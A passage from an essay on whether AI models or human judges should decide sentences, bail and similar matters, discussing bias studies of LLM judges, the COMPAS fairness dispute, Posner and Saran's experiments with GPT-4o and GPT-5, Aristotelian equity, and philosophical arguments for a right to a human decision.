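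Consistency can also hide bias, because a model that makes the same mistake in every case produces no variation to reveal it. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* analysed 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six language models and found that on average they gave heterosexual defendants longer sentences than LGBTQ ones. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports modest improvements on humans overall. Five models were less influenced than people by prestige, especially credentials, but more inclined to judge someone favourably simply for being a victim.

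*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 16 models as judges and found that more accurate predictions went with more bias. A possible reason is that a model that reproduces the courts' decisions more closely also reproduces their prejudices. If so, a high score against past decisions partly measures how faithfully a model copies their faults. Another Haifa study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), reports a strong correlation between models' sentences and those of real courts. This could help a lawyer forecast a sentence, but it doesn't show whether the sentence was right. Researchers can choose other standards, such as fidelity to precedent, which Posner and Saran examined in one model in *Judge AI* (2025), but they then have to defend that choice.

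### Which errors matter

Risk scores seem to avoid this difficulty, because a prediction that someone will reoffend eventually turns out true or false. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to make such predictions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS's mistakes differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white ones to have received a high-risk score, and among those who did, white defendants were more likely to have received a low one. The company behind COMPAS, now called Equivant, rejected the criticism, mainly on the grounds that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants.

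Both sides could be right about the numbers, as an example with two groups of 100 defendants shows. In the first group 50 people will reoffend, and in the second 20 will. A program labels 50 people in the first group as high risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. The label is equally reliable in both groups, since 60 per cent of those who receive it reoffend. The program also misses 40 per cent of reoffenders in each group. But it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 40 per cent, compared with 8 of 80 in the second, or 10 per cent.

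The developers could set a stricter threshold for the first group, so that fewer harmless people received the label. But the label would then probably mean a higher risk in that group than in the other, and the program would be judged unfair to the other group instead. When recorded rates of reoffending differ and the predictions are imperfect, a program cannot make the label equally reliable for both groups and also equalise the rates of both kinds of mistake. More accurate predictions reduce the conflict, but somebody still has to choose which inequality to accept.

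Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), observes that much of the dispute seems to depend on which conception of fairness one adopts. She adds that COMPAS has not been especially accurate, so it is a poor example of machines beating people. Her bank example shows that the same choice arises where race is not at issue. A bank may want a credit program to avoid bad loans even if that means refusing many people who would have repaid, so a program that wrongly refuses them is still doing its job well.

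Even the records used to check whether a risk score was right depend on earlier choices. Courts and researchers usually learn of a new offence through an arrest. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, people who break the law equally often will have different records, and a program that predicts those records perfectly will reproduce that difference in its scores.

None of this favours an unaided human judge, who also makes both kinds of mistake, probably without knowing how often. Nobody can adjust her threshold by a known amount. ProPublica could show what COMPAS got wrong because it had thousands of the program's scores to check. The dispute shows that accuracy cannot settle which mistakes are worse, but not that people who avoid stating their preference have a better one.

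### Predicting and valuing

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap and leaves judgement to people. They define judgement as working out how much each possible outcome is worth, which is narrower than the sense philosophers have revived. The economists argue that human judgement becomes more valuable as prediction improves, because a forecast is of little use to someone who does not know what they want.

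Suppose a program estimates that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of reoffending, and a court must decide whether to hold him before trial. If the court thinks that releasing someone who reoffends is three times as bad as holding someone who would not have, the expected harm of release is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6. The expected harm of holding him is 0.8 × 1, or 0.8, so the court should release him. If the court thinks the first mistake is five times as bad, the expected harm of release rises to 1, and it should hold him. The prediction is the same in both cases, and however accurate the program became, the court would still have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

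Dawes describes a case of this division from long before modern AI. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a new bullet that would better stop an armed person from firing back. Opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Each side argued for its favourite bullet and found ballistics experts to support it. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the questions. They asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the answers came down to stopping power, less serious injury and less danger to bystanders. They then asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on these points alone. The policymakers could not agree on how much each point should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. The resulting bullet stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city adopted it.

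The method worked partly because, as the ratings showed, both sides had been wrong to assume that a more effective bullet must be more harmful. All but eight of the bullets were worse than some rival on one of these two measures and no better on the other. Choosing among those eight still depended on values, and giving the two measures equal weight was also a choice, which nobody had argued for.

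Separating machine prediction from human value judgements was easier when machines produced only probabilities. The models in the Haifa study produced criminal sentences. A sentence combines a view of the offender with a view of what punishment is for, and a reader cannot separate the two from the number alone. MAI-DxO weighs the cost of a test against what the result might reveal, so its choice of tests reflects somebody's view of how much a better chance of the right diagnosis is worth. People also ask language models directly what they should do, and they often think highly of the answers, as the comparison with a newspaper ethicist showed.

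An economist might reply that such advice is only more prediction. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb themselves accept that a machine could learn to predict people's judgement from enough examples. A patient might have to choose between a treatment that would probably give her four more months and one that would let her spend the time she has at home. A model with enough information about her might predict her choice, perhaps better than her doctor or her son could. That prediction could be very useful if she were unconscious.

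If she is awake and undecided, she wants to know what is worth choosing. A forecast of her own choice does not tell her that, just as a forecast of the panel's verdict could not help the panel reach one. The forecast is also hard to test once she has heard it. Dawes mentions a waiter who thinks that certain customers tip badly, serves them carelessly and gets the poor tip he expected. Similarly, a patient who takes a model's advice may come to value what it recommended, so her later satisfaction would be weak evidence that the advice had suited her.

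Predicting what will happen is therefore still different from judging what it is worth, but models can now contribute to both, and they may well suggest a consideration that the patient or the court had overlooked. Tests of accuracy can still assess the forecast of four months, but they cannot measure how much four months at home are worth.

### When people should give way

The case against human judgement succeeds for predictions that people can later check. If a formula or model has done better than experts on similar cases, and everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake and how bad each mistake is, an institution needs a better reason than the experts' experience or confidence to prefer their estimate. In one study, bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years and got 74 per cent of the firms right. Ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities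 alone got 80 per cent right.

People often object that the formula is not very good either. When Dawes argued for a formula in graduate admissions, a dean pointed out that its correlation with later success was only 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the committee, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that a weak prediction is still better than a weaker one, and that the dean was assuming, without evidence, that somebody could predict the rest. Much of a 20-year-old's later career may depend on luck. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although nobody had identified a clinician who did better. It is easier to remember an error that any doctor would have avoided than to notice the errors that the formula prevented.

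Dawes sat on a committee at Oregon that had to decide which departments would lose fellowships. In 1970 he suggested a points system based on merit and need, and his colleagues told him that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later they adopted one because they found they could not defend cutting people's fellowships on intuition. They still had to decide what counted as merit and need.

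## When a judge departs from a rule, is that error or judgement?

The Oregon committee wrote its own points system and could revise it the next year. A judge usually has to apply law that other people made, and sometimes she reaches a result that the law does not seem to allow. She may have misread the law or favoured one side, or she may have noticed that the law, though sound in general, fits the case badly.

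Legal formalists think judges should decide cases using only statutes, precedents and other legal materials. Legal realists answer that judges also respond to morality, policy and sympathy, and many think judges sometimes should. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran brought language models into this dispute by giving them two cases that US federal judges had already decided in experiments.

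### A war crimes appeal

The first case comes from the trial of Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer of the Yugoslav army, who had supported a Serb force that attacked Muslim civilians. His appeal depended on whether helping such a force is a crime only if the helper "specifically directed" the help towards its crimes. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave a version of this appeal to 31 judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. Each judge decided alone whether to uphold the conviction.

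Some judges received a precedent that made specific direction unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, while others received one that required it, which favoured reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, though law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The rates at which the judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 per cent. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports the opposite pattern among 91 elite American law students, who followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

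In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows the percentage of decisions that upheld the conviction. The judges' figures include a correction for three judges who voted to reverse even though their written reasons supported the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Upholding | 100 | 40 | 91 |
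| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Upholding | 96 | 100 | 92 |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Reversal | 80 | 83 | 60 |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Reversal | 72 | 88 | 61 |

The precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character made no statistically significant difference. Still, GPT-4o was less strictly formalist than the students. It upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when the precedent favoured reversal, perhaps because it had learned that most appeals fail. This was permissible because the precedent was only persuasive and did not bind the court.

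Sympathy alone does not fully explain the judges' results. Sparing Horvat was easiest when the precedent favoured him, yet judges upheld his conviction 83 per cent of the time in that version. Judges were lenient to him only when the precedent was against him. Only about eight judges read each version, so a few votes could account for this pattern.

A larger experiment suggests that the weak effect of precedent was not just chance. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and barely detected any effect of precedent. They estimated that precedent mattered less than the defendant's irrelevant traits or an arbitrary reference figure for sentence length.

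### An accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second case involves a more ordinary problem, choice of law. Beatrice Parker is badly injured while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She can recover all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

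Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave this case to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes each. Some sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, which had to follow a rule that fixed the deciding fact in advance. They had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, which uses a standard that leaves the judge to weigh several facts. Its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, considering where the injury occurred, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred.

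Drawing on South Dakota precedents, Klerman and Spamann treated the state where both friends lived at the time of the accident as the correct answer under the standard. The accident always happened in the other state, so the rule and the standard gave different results. They also varied which state was which and which friend was more sympathetic. One might be a paramedic, for example, and the other a drug dealer.

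In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-5 on each of the eight versions 25 times, and it gave the supposedly correct answer all 200 times. The judges gave that answer 32 times out of 61, or 52 per cent. Sympathy had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges.

The judges gave the expected answer about half the time overall, in 10 of 13 cases under the Wyoming rule but only 22 of 48 under the South Dakota standard. So 26 of the 29 departures occurred under the South Dakota standard, where it is less clear that there was a single right answer. The legal commentary that South Dakota follows says only that the state where both parties live is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who weighed the factors differently was necessarily wrong.

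Many of those judges did make a plain mistake, however. Rodgers had moved to South Dakota after the accident, and 14 of the 26 wrote that he and Parker lived in different states. The legally relevant fact is where they lived when the accident happened.

### Aristotle's correction

The best defence of a judge who departs from a rule is Aristotle's account of equity. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he explains that every law is general, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. Lawmakers therefore write for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes give the wrong result. When it does, the equitable judge decides as the lawmaker would have if he had been present and known the facts. Aristotle compares equity to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

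Suppose a rule bans all vehicles from a park, and an ambulance drives in to reach a collapsed jogger. Fining the driver would follow the rule but defeat any purpose its writers could have had. A judge who lets the driver off is correcting the rule in a way they would accept, so she is exercising judgement rather than making a mistake.

This defence does not cover every departure that seems kind. A judge may refuse to apply the Kansas cap because $250,000 is too little for someone with Parker's injuries. But a cap on damages affects only people whose losses exceed it, so the legislators who passed it had such people in mind. They may have been wrong, and fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps as unconstitutional. Still, a judge who quietly avoids the cap is overruling the legislators, because they did not overlook such cases.

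She has a better equitable argument against the Wyoming rule. Applying the law of the place where an accident happened usually makes sense, because the people involved often have a connection with that place. If two friends from Nebraska crash on a trip through Kansas, the place may be largely a coincidence. A judge could reasonably say that whoever made the rule was not thinking of people like them. The larger award would then follow from her argument without being the reason for it.

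### How to tell equity from error

A judge who departs from the law for a good reason should respond to facts that matter morally and ignore those that don't. In the accident case, the judges were not influenced by which friend was more likeable, but they did seem to care about compensation. They chose Nebraska law, which did not cap compensation, in 23 of the 33 cases where it was the expected answer (70 per cent) and in 19 of the 28 where it was not (68 per cent), so the expected answer made hardly any difference. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, describe this as some bias in favour of the plaintiff. They also note that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident. An experiment that put the cap in Nebraska law instead of Kansas law would show more clearly whether the judges wanted full compensation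 for Parker.

The war crimes case needs a similar correction, because Horvat and Vuković differ in nationality as well as remorse. Remorse can be a reason for a shorter sentence, though hardly for deciding that no crime took place, and nationality is a reason for neither. If judges were lenient to a remorseful Serb and harsh to an unrepentant Croat, that would at least rule out national bias, the ugliest explanation of their votes.

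Agreement between judges is also evidence. In one version of the accident case, 13 judges read the same file, and seven chose Nebraska law while six chose Kansas law, a difference of half a million dollars to Parker. A standard can allow two defensible answers, so the split does not prove that anyone was careless. But differences between cases cannot explain it, and if some judges would have decided differently a week later, part of it is noise.

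The reasons judges give can also help to tell error from judgement. Two of the three judges who departed from the Wyoming rule said they were using a public-policy exception to avoid the cap, so a higher court could rule on whether the exception went that far. Only one of the 26 who departed from the supposed answer in South Dakota mentioned the cap. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character. A realist may reply that convention requires judges to give purely legal reasons, so a judge could have had a decent moral reason and not stated it. But the losing side cannot challenge an unstated reason, and the judge is hardly answerable for it.

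Mistakes can be hard to separate from judgement even within a single opinion. Posner and Saran quote a South Dakota judge who chose Kansas law because the car, the accident and the medical treatment were all there. The judge considered the shared home in Nebraska "trivial" by comparison, which is the kind of weighing the standard allows. But the same judge suggested that Rodgers had lived in Nebraska only by chance, because of a prison term, although according to the file both friends had lived there all their lives. Correcting the mistake and asking the judge to decide again would show how much it mattered.

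We can also test some departures by their results. Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to flee. Many judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime, an approach that Posner and Saran suggest can be called realism. The study, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, found that a statistical model could have cut the number of people jailed by 41.9 per cent without any increase in crime. If the judges were jailing extra people to keep the public safe, their decisions should have led to less crime than the model's.

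### Posner's doubts about formalist machines

Posner does not think his experiments favour machine judges. In *Judge AI*, he and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students, and students are not better judges than professionals. This does not follow, because students may be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring whether a defendant is likeable, just as a learner driver may be worse than an experienced one but more careful about the speed limit.

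He returned to the argument in a lecture on 16 April 2026. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked the audience whether they would want law students to be judges, and named three obstacles to replacing human judges with AI. An AI system cannot reliably explain its decisions, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced those decisions. Courts also operate within hierarchies and political pressures that would be hard to reproduce. And models learn from the "official story" that judges tell in their opinions, which leaves out much of what influences their decisions.

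The first obstacle applies to people too, since Posner's own comparison relies on judges whose written reasons did not mention what had apparently influenced them. The obstacle that published opinions give only the official story is more specific to machines, but it is a disadvantage only if the unofficial part is worth learning. A model trained on published opinions is worse for missing that part if the opinions leave out equity, but better if they leave out partiality towards some defendants.

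Posner expects judges to use AI more and more behind the scenes. He and Saran can imagine it settling small disputes that need only mechanical rule-following, subject to human review. For a case that could go either way, Posner said he would rather have "a human to flip the coin", because people could then argue about the result. He seems to value having somebody to argue with, which is a reason to want an answerable person even when nobody can judge better than chance.

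### Each case on its own merits

The philosopher and computer scientist Reuben Binns gives a different reason for involving a person. People who want human judgement to temper algorithms often assume that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), he calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it.

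If a simple risk-scoring program refuses a man bail because 40 per cent of people with his age and record fail to appear in court, it treats him as a member of a group. Adding his job and address makes the group smaller, but the program still predicts his conduct from other people's. A judge with discretion can ask why he missed his last hearing and learn that he was in hospital. She can give this fact weight even if nobody has recorded it as a category.

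A language model can also read that the man was in hospital, without anyone first turning this into a category. Binns could say that the model still draws on patterns in what other people have written, but the judge draws on other people too. She knows what a hospital stay does to someone's plans because she has seen or heard of such cases, and Aristotle thought practical wisdom required this kind of experience. If individual justice forbids all generalisation, human judges cannot provide it either. A more modest version would require the decision-maker to be open to any relevant fact about the person, including one that no earlier case contained. People can meet that requirement, but it is much less obvious that machines cannot.

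Individual justice also produces the inconsistency seen in sentencing. Thirteen judges had identical files on Parker's case, and the size of her award would have depended on which of them decided it.

### Can a model find out what a law means?

Formalism is most attractive when the law has a meaning that anyone can look up, and some judges hope that language models will help them find it. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He proposed that judges seeking the ordinary meaning of legal words should consider asking a language model, because such models have learned from so much ordinary language. Supporters say this would replace a judge's intuition with empirical evidence.

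In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) grant that a model might one day reproduce ordinary people's answers very closely, but argue that this would not make interpretation empirical. Somebody would still have to decide how much context to include. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), two Supreme Court justices both looked for the ordinary meaning of a 1964 ban on discrimination because of "sex", but disagreed about whether it protected gay and transgender employees. They differed partly over whether attitudes in 1964 helped to explain the words, a question that neither a survey of usage nor a model could settle.

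Pruss and Allen also point out that judges ask what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean, not how any actual group of people understands them, and that deciding what is reasonable involves values. In one study, researchers tried different prompts until a model's answers about what counts as a "vehicle" roughly matched a survey. Pruss and Allen object that this merely reproduced a result the researchers had already chosen as correct. In their view, even a perfect forecast of public opinion could not replace a court's own decision about whether a girl who cycled into the playground had broken the law.

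GPT-5's perfect score likewise does not show that the South Dakota standard has one right answer. Somebody first had to decide that it did, and the model then gave that answer in all 100 of its South Dakota decisions. GPT-4.1 was just as consistent, but it always followed the standard and never followed the Wyoming rule, apparently because it relied on the friends' shared home whatever the state's law was.

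Pruss and Allen show that consulting a model does not remove the judge's discretion, but a judge who consults nothing has discretion too. Arbel (2025) notes in *The Silicon Reasonable Person* that judges who say what ordinary people would find reasonable are often accused of relying on elite intuitions, and that only wealthy litigants can afford surveys of ordinary people. A model could cheaply show a judge that her intuition is unusual, but she would still have to decide whether it was wrong.

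### A model with discretion

Posner and Saran tested whether telling GPT-4o to use discretion would make it apply the law less rigidly. When they told it to consider sympathy for the defendant, it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. How sympathetic the defendant was still had no significant effect on its decisions, and the effect of the precedent disappeared, so its decisions became less faithful to the law without becoming more lenient. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it upheld Horvat's conviction every time and defended the law on policy grounds.

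GPT-4o could, however, describe what other approaches would involve. Posner and Saran gave it a famous article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide.

Newer language models are not always as rigid as GPT-4o. Posner and Saran ran eight tests on ones that could read the full documents, and the defendant's character made a difference in four of the tests, once in the opposite direction from the judges. But treating Horvat more leniently does not show that a model has discretion, since it may only share the judges' weakness.

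Training a model on judges' decisions would have the same problem, because the model would learn their mistake about where Rodgers lived along with any equity they showed. Training it only on their published opinions would teach it only their official reasons. Developers would do better to train it to ask, as Aristotle's judge does, what the lawmakers failed to foresee. They could test it on pairs of cases, such as an ambulance in the park and a motorist cutting through it because he is late for work. A model with good discretion would excuse only the ambulance driver, say openly that it was departing from the rule's wording, and reach the same decisions when an irrelevant detail changed.

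GPT-4o already did a little of this in the accident case. In seven of the 21 decisions where it wrongly chose Nebraska law, its opinion mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. None of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned this. More than half of GPT-4o's 21 opinions also repeated the judges' mistake about where the friends lived, so they were not good examples of equity, but they revealed more than the judges did about what might have influenced the choice.

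If a model passed such tests, the charge of blind formalism would no longer apply to it, but other objections would remain. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would produce them from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This objection resembles the complaint that an autonomous weapon does not act for the right reasons, and it would apply equally to a model that never departed from a rule.

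Discretion also raises a question of authority that rule-following mostly avoids. A judge who corrects a law acts in the lawmaker's place, but usually in one case at a time, and a higher court can reverse her. If many courts used the same model, its developer's training would help determine when all of them departed from the law, and the model would repeat a bad correction in similar cases. A legislature could authorise a model to depart from statutes and specify when, but those instructions would also be general, and eventually a case would arise that the legislature had not foreseen.

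## What is owed to the person who is judged?

Suppose two men commit the same kind of robbery and have the same criminal record. A judge hears the first man's case and sentences him to six years in prison. A program processes the second man's file and also sets his sentence at six years, and a panel of experienced judges agrees that six years is right for both. The second man can't complain about the length of his sentence, but several philosophers think the court has still wronged him, because no person decided that he should lose six years of his life.

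The example sets aside noise, bias and error, which most arguments for and against machine judges are about. Better engineering could not remove any wrong that remains. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser looked for a wrong of this kind in autonomous weapons.

### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka makes the fullest case that a wrong remains. She focuses mainly on people whose roles already give them duties to one another, such as judge and defendant or doctor and patient. Her examples include sentencing someone to life in prison and refusing to pay for a patient's life-saving treatment.

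Susienka's argument begins with what Stephen Darwall, in 1977, called recognition respect, which means giving a person's standing its due weight when deciding how to treat them. Unlike admiration, it does not have to be earned. A judge may think that a robber behaved contemptibly and still owe him this respect. When a decision will take away someone's liberty or life, Susienka argues, respecting him requires a person who understands what it will mean for him in particular, makes the decision her own, and tells him. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, which a program cannot do even if it produces the right prison sentence.

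Suppose the robber has a four-year-old daughter who will be ten when he is released. A judge might consider this and conclude that it should not change the sentence. The judge has still faced what she is doing to him and to the child, whereas an official who reads out a program's result has only reported a decision. Susienka thinks something would be wrong with a judge who felt nothing when making such a decision.

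Susienka grants that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but says that they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share. A human judge knows that she too could fall ill or lose her freedom. Even if a future system could bear the weight of judging, Susienka adds, we would have to ask whether people may hand this duty to something that does not have the same relationship to the defendant as a human judge. This second point helps her argument because nobody has a good test for whether anything matters to a machine.

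One might reply that giving a man's standing its due weight only means giving his interests the right weight in the result. If the program counted the daughter exactly as a good judge would, it is hard to say what it left out. The reply is less convincing where a decision also conveys an attitude. If a company's software sent a grieving employee a well-worded letter of condolence, the letter would mean little to her once she learned that nobody at the company knew of the death. A criminal sentence also conveys an attitude, since a court uses it to condemn what the offender did as well as to set his punishment. The comparison helps Susienka less when a patient is refused funding for a treatment, because the refusal is not meant to condemn anyone and the patient mainly wants the treatment.

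### Wronged without a mistake

People often object that nobody is to blame when a machine makes a mistake, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost an "ethics sink". They argue that these sinks come from the way people design organisations, and that AI does not make them inevitable. If so, a government could close the gap by naming an official who must answer for every error and compensate the victims.

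That would not help the second robber, because the program made no error. Susienka says her concern is different, and she avoids the term "responsibility gap" for that reason. In her cases it is usually clear who had the duty. In the robber's case it was the judge, who was in the courtroom but did not take it up.

### The dignity of those who delegate

Susienka also claims people who hand over such decisions lower their own dignity. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy depends on ordinary people helping to form the values they live by. In his view, people who feel shut out lose "effective responsibility", the sense that what their society does is partly up to them. Susienka fears that citizens who let machines decide will come to think they have nothing to contribute.

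The legal scholar Norman Spaulding, whom she quotes, holds that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Under the Fugitive Slave Act, American judges had to decide whether to send escaped slaves back to their owners. A judge who has to give such an order may begin to doubt the law, and some people refused to obey the Act. If a program had applied it correctly in every case, officials would not have had that occasion to doubt it.

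This second claim cannot settle what the court owes the robber. He has no duty to accept a worse sentence so that a judge can exercise her capacities, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein are right to be wary of officials who resist rules because the rules make them feel like cogs in a machine. But Spaulding's point does matter for the robber, because if the law he is sentenced under is cruel, he has an interest in somebody having to look at its effect on him.

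### Explaining, answering and hearing

John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion without requiring judges to feel anything in particular. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024), he chooses a test that favours machines, leaving aside mercy and equity and asking only whether officials' decisions match the law they have announced. Machines might do well at this, since they do not get tired or take bribes. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, has argued that if a machine's opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers as well as a judge's do, it should not matter how the machine arrived at them.

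Tasioulas replies that decisions should match the law because people can then work out what it requires and plan their lives around it. The law treats them as able to reason, and he thinks a decision that merely coincides with the law respects this ability less than one somebody reached because the law required it. He takes his model from Plato's *Laws*, where the free doctor explains the illness, learns from the patient and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. The slave doctor prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and rushes off to the next patient.

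The robber is owed an explanation, and Tasioulas sets four conditions for a good one. It must exist, the robber must be able to understand it, it must justify the sentence, and it must be what produced the sentence. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. It was often right, although snow is not a reason to classify an animal as a wolf. A program might reach a sentence of six years based on something equally irrelevant, and another program might then write a sound legal opinion supporting it. Tasioulas calls such an opinion "fool's gold". The war crimes experiment suggested that human judges can write such opinions too.

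Tasioulas's second argument would hold even if machines explained themselves perfectly. A judge commits herself to applying the law and to the claim that it requires six years in this case. She could have refused, so she can stand behind her decision and the robber can hold her accountable for it. The people who built and installed the program are responsible too, but only for the system as a whole, and to everyone it affects. Tasioulas thinks that when the program decides, nobody is responsible directly to the robber for his particular sentence.

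This seems to me the best reason to think the second robber has a complaint. If the judge has understood his case and would defend the sentence to his face, she is answerable to him even if the sentence doesn't trouble her. Susienka asks for more than this, but nobody can check what a judge feels, and a judge could easily pretend to be burdened.

Tasioulas adds that a trial lets the defendant and the judge recognise each other as people who can reason. The defendant argues that he acted lawfully, and the judge shows in her reasons that she considered his argument. The same law binds the judge, who could one day be a defendant herself.

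These points do not apply to every decision. Tasioulas's *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) contrasts sentencing with cancer diagnosis, where an accurate result may be all that matters and few patients would mind if a machine produced it. This is compatible with Susienka's concern for patients, because diagnosing a tumour is a different task from deciding to refuse a patient an expensive drug. The patient needs the diagnosis to be correct, but somebody should have to answer to her for the refusal.

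In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas describes the right to a human decision as primarily a right to have a person decide, rather than a right to appeal against a machine's decision. He compares it to trial by jury, which many people would keep even if a panel of experts reached better verdicts. He accepts that the hard part is working out which decisions the right covers. A white paper from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI (2024), of which he was the first director, proposes a qualified version of the right that would prohibit AI from making certain decisions and let people opt out of others or appeal against them.

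### Huq's alternative

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq (2020) examines four kinds of justification for this right: accuracy, the interests of the person judged, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. He finds that none of them supports a general right. Susienka nevertheless cites him, alongside Tasioulas, as an advocate of the right, a reading that the article's title encourages.

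Huq first defines the right. Like Stader, he notes that every program's output depends on human choices. He therefore argues that the right only makes sense as a claim to have a person consider the case after the machine has classified it, which is less than Tasioulas wants.

Huq then denies that human decision-makers reliably treat people with respect. An official in a crowded welfare office may rank people in minutes, discuss their failings in front of them, and take a dislike to them. He suggests that an impersonal system could spare them this humiliation, and mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

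Huq also considers Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She got help only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Her case seems to be a strong argument for human review, but Huq warns that people with bad claims, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will appeal too. A reviewer cannot always tell them from the Catherines, and people with money and education are more likely to appeal. Human discretion can also create unfairness. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some districts.

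Huq therefore prefers a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". A system would have to learn from sound data, meet accepted standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he explains that a person relying on this right would argue that the machine was systematically faulty, not that it had misclassified her in particular.

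This would do little for Catherine Taylor if the check worked well for nearly everyone else. Someone whom a computer has confused with another person should not have to show that the whole system is defective. But Huq is right that Taylor's case concerns a mistake, so it cannot establish a right to a human decision when the machine makes no mistake.

Huq takes one version of the demand for individual treatment more seriously. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If they are wrong, the owner's mistake needs no special explanation, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight, because her belief was supposed to depend on what was on the screen. Similarly, if a court convicts a man of theft because nine in ten people like him steal, it would have convicted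 him whether or not he stole. The threat of punishment then gives him no reason to be honest. Huq accepts this as an objection to finding people guilty on general statistics, but not to predicting what they will do, and he points out that machines can use evidence about individuals too.

This is a better argument for Susienka's position than one she gives herself. She says that people deserve a judgement about their own case, not a report about people who resemble them in a few respects, because we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. That claim is too strong, since a patient who learns that an operation succeeds nine times in ten has learned something useful about her own prospects. Susienka's objection to such figures is sound when a court uses them to establish what somebody has already done.

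A well-calibrated program sentenced the second robber, so Huq's right entitles him to nothing more. Huq suspects that the wish to have a person decide as well is little more than an aesthetic preference, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. They may, but many forms of respect depend on custom, and a family that learned of a soldier's death from an automated text message would have good reason to feel insulted, even if people in another century might not. If customs changed, the program's sentence might no longer convey disrespect, but there would still be nobody who had to answer to the robber when he said that six years was too long.

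In practice, Huq and his opponents might agree about the robber. Huq says that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, and choosing a sentence surely has one. But his reason is that machines could not make such decisions well in 2020 or for the foreseeable future. As models improve at moral reasoning, his reason for keeping them out of sentencing weakens, whereas Tasioulas's does not.

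### When people do no better

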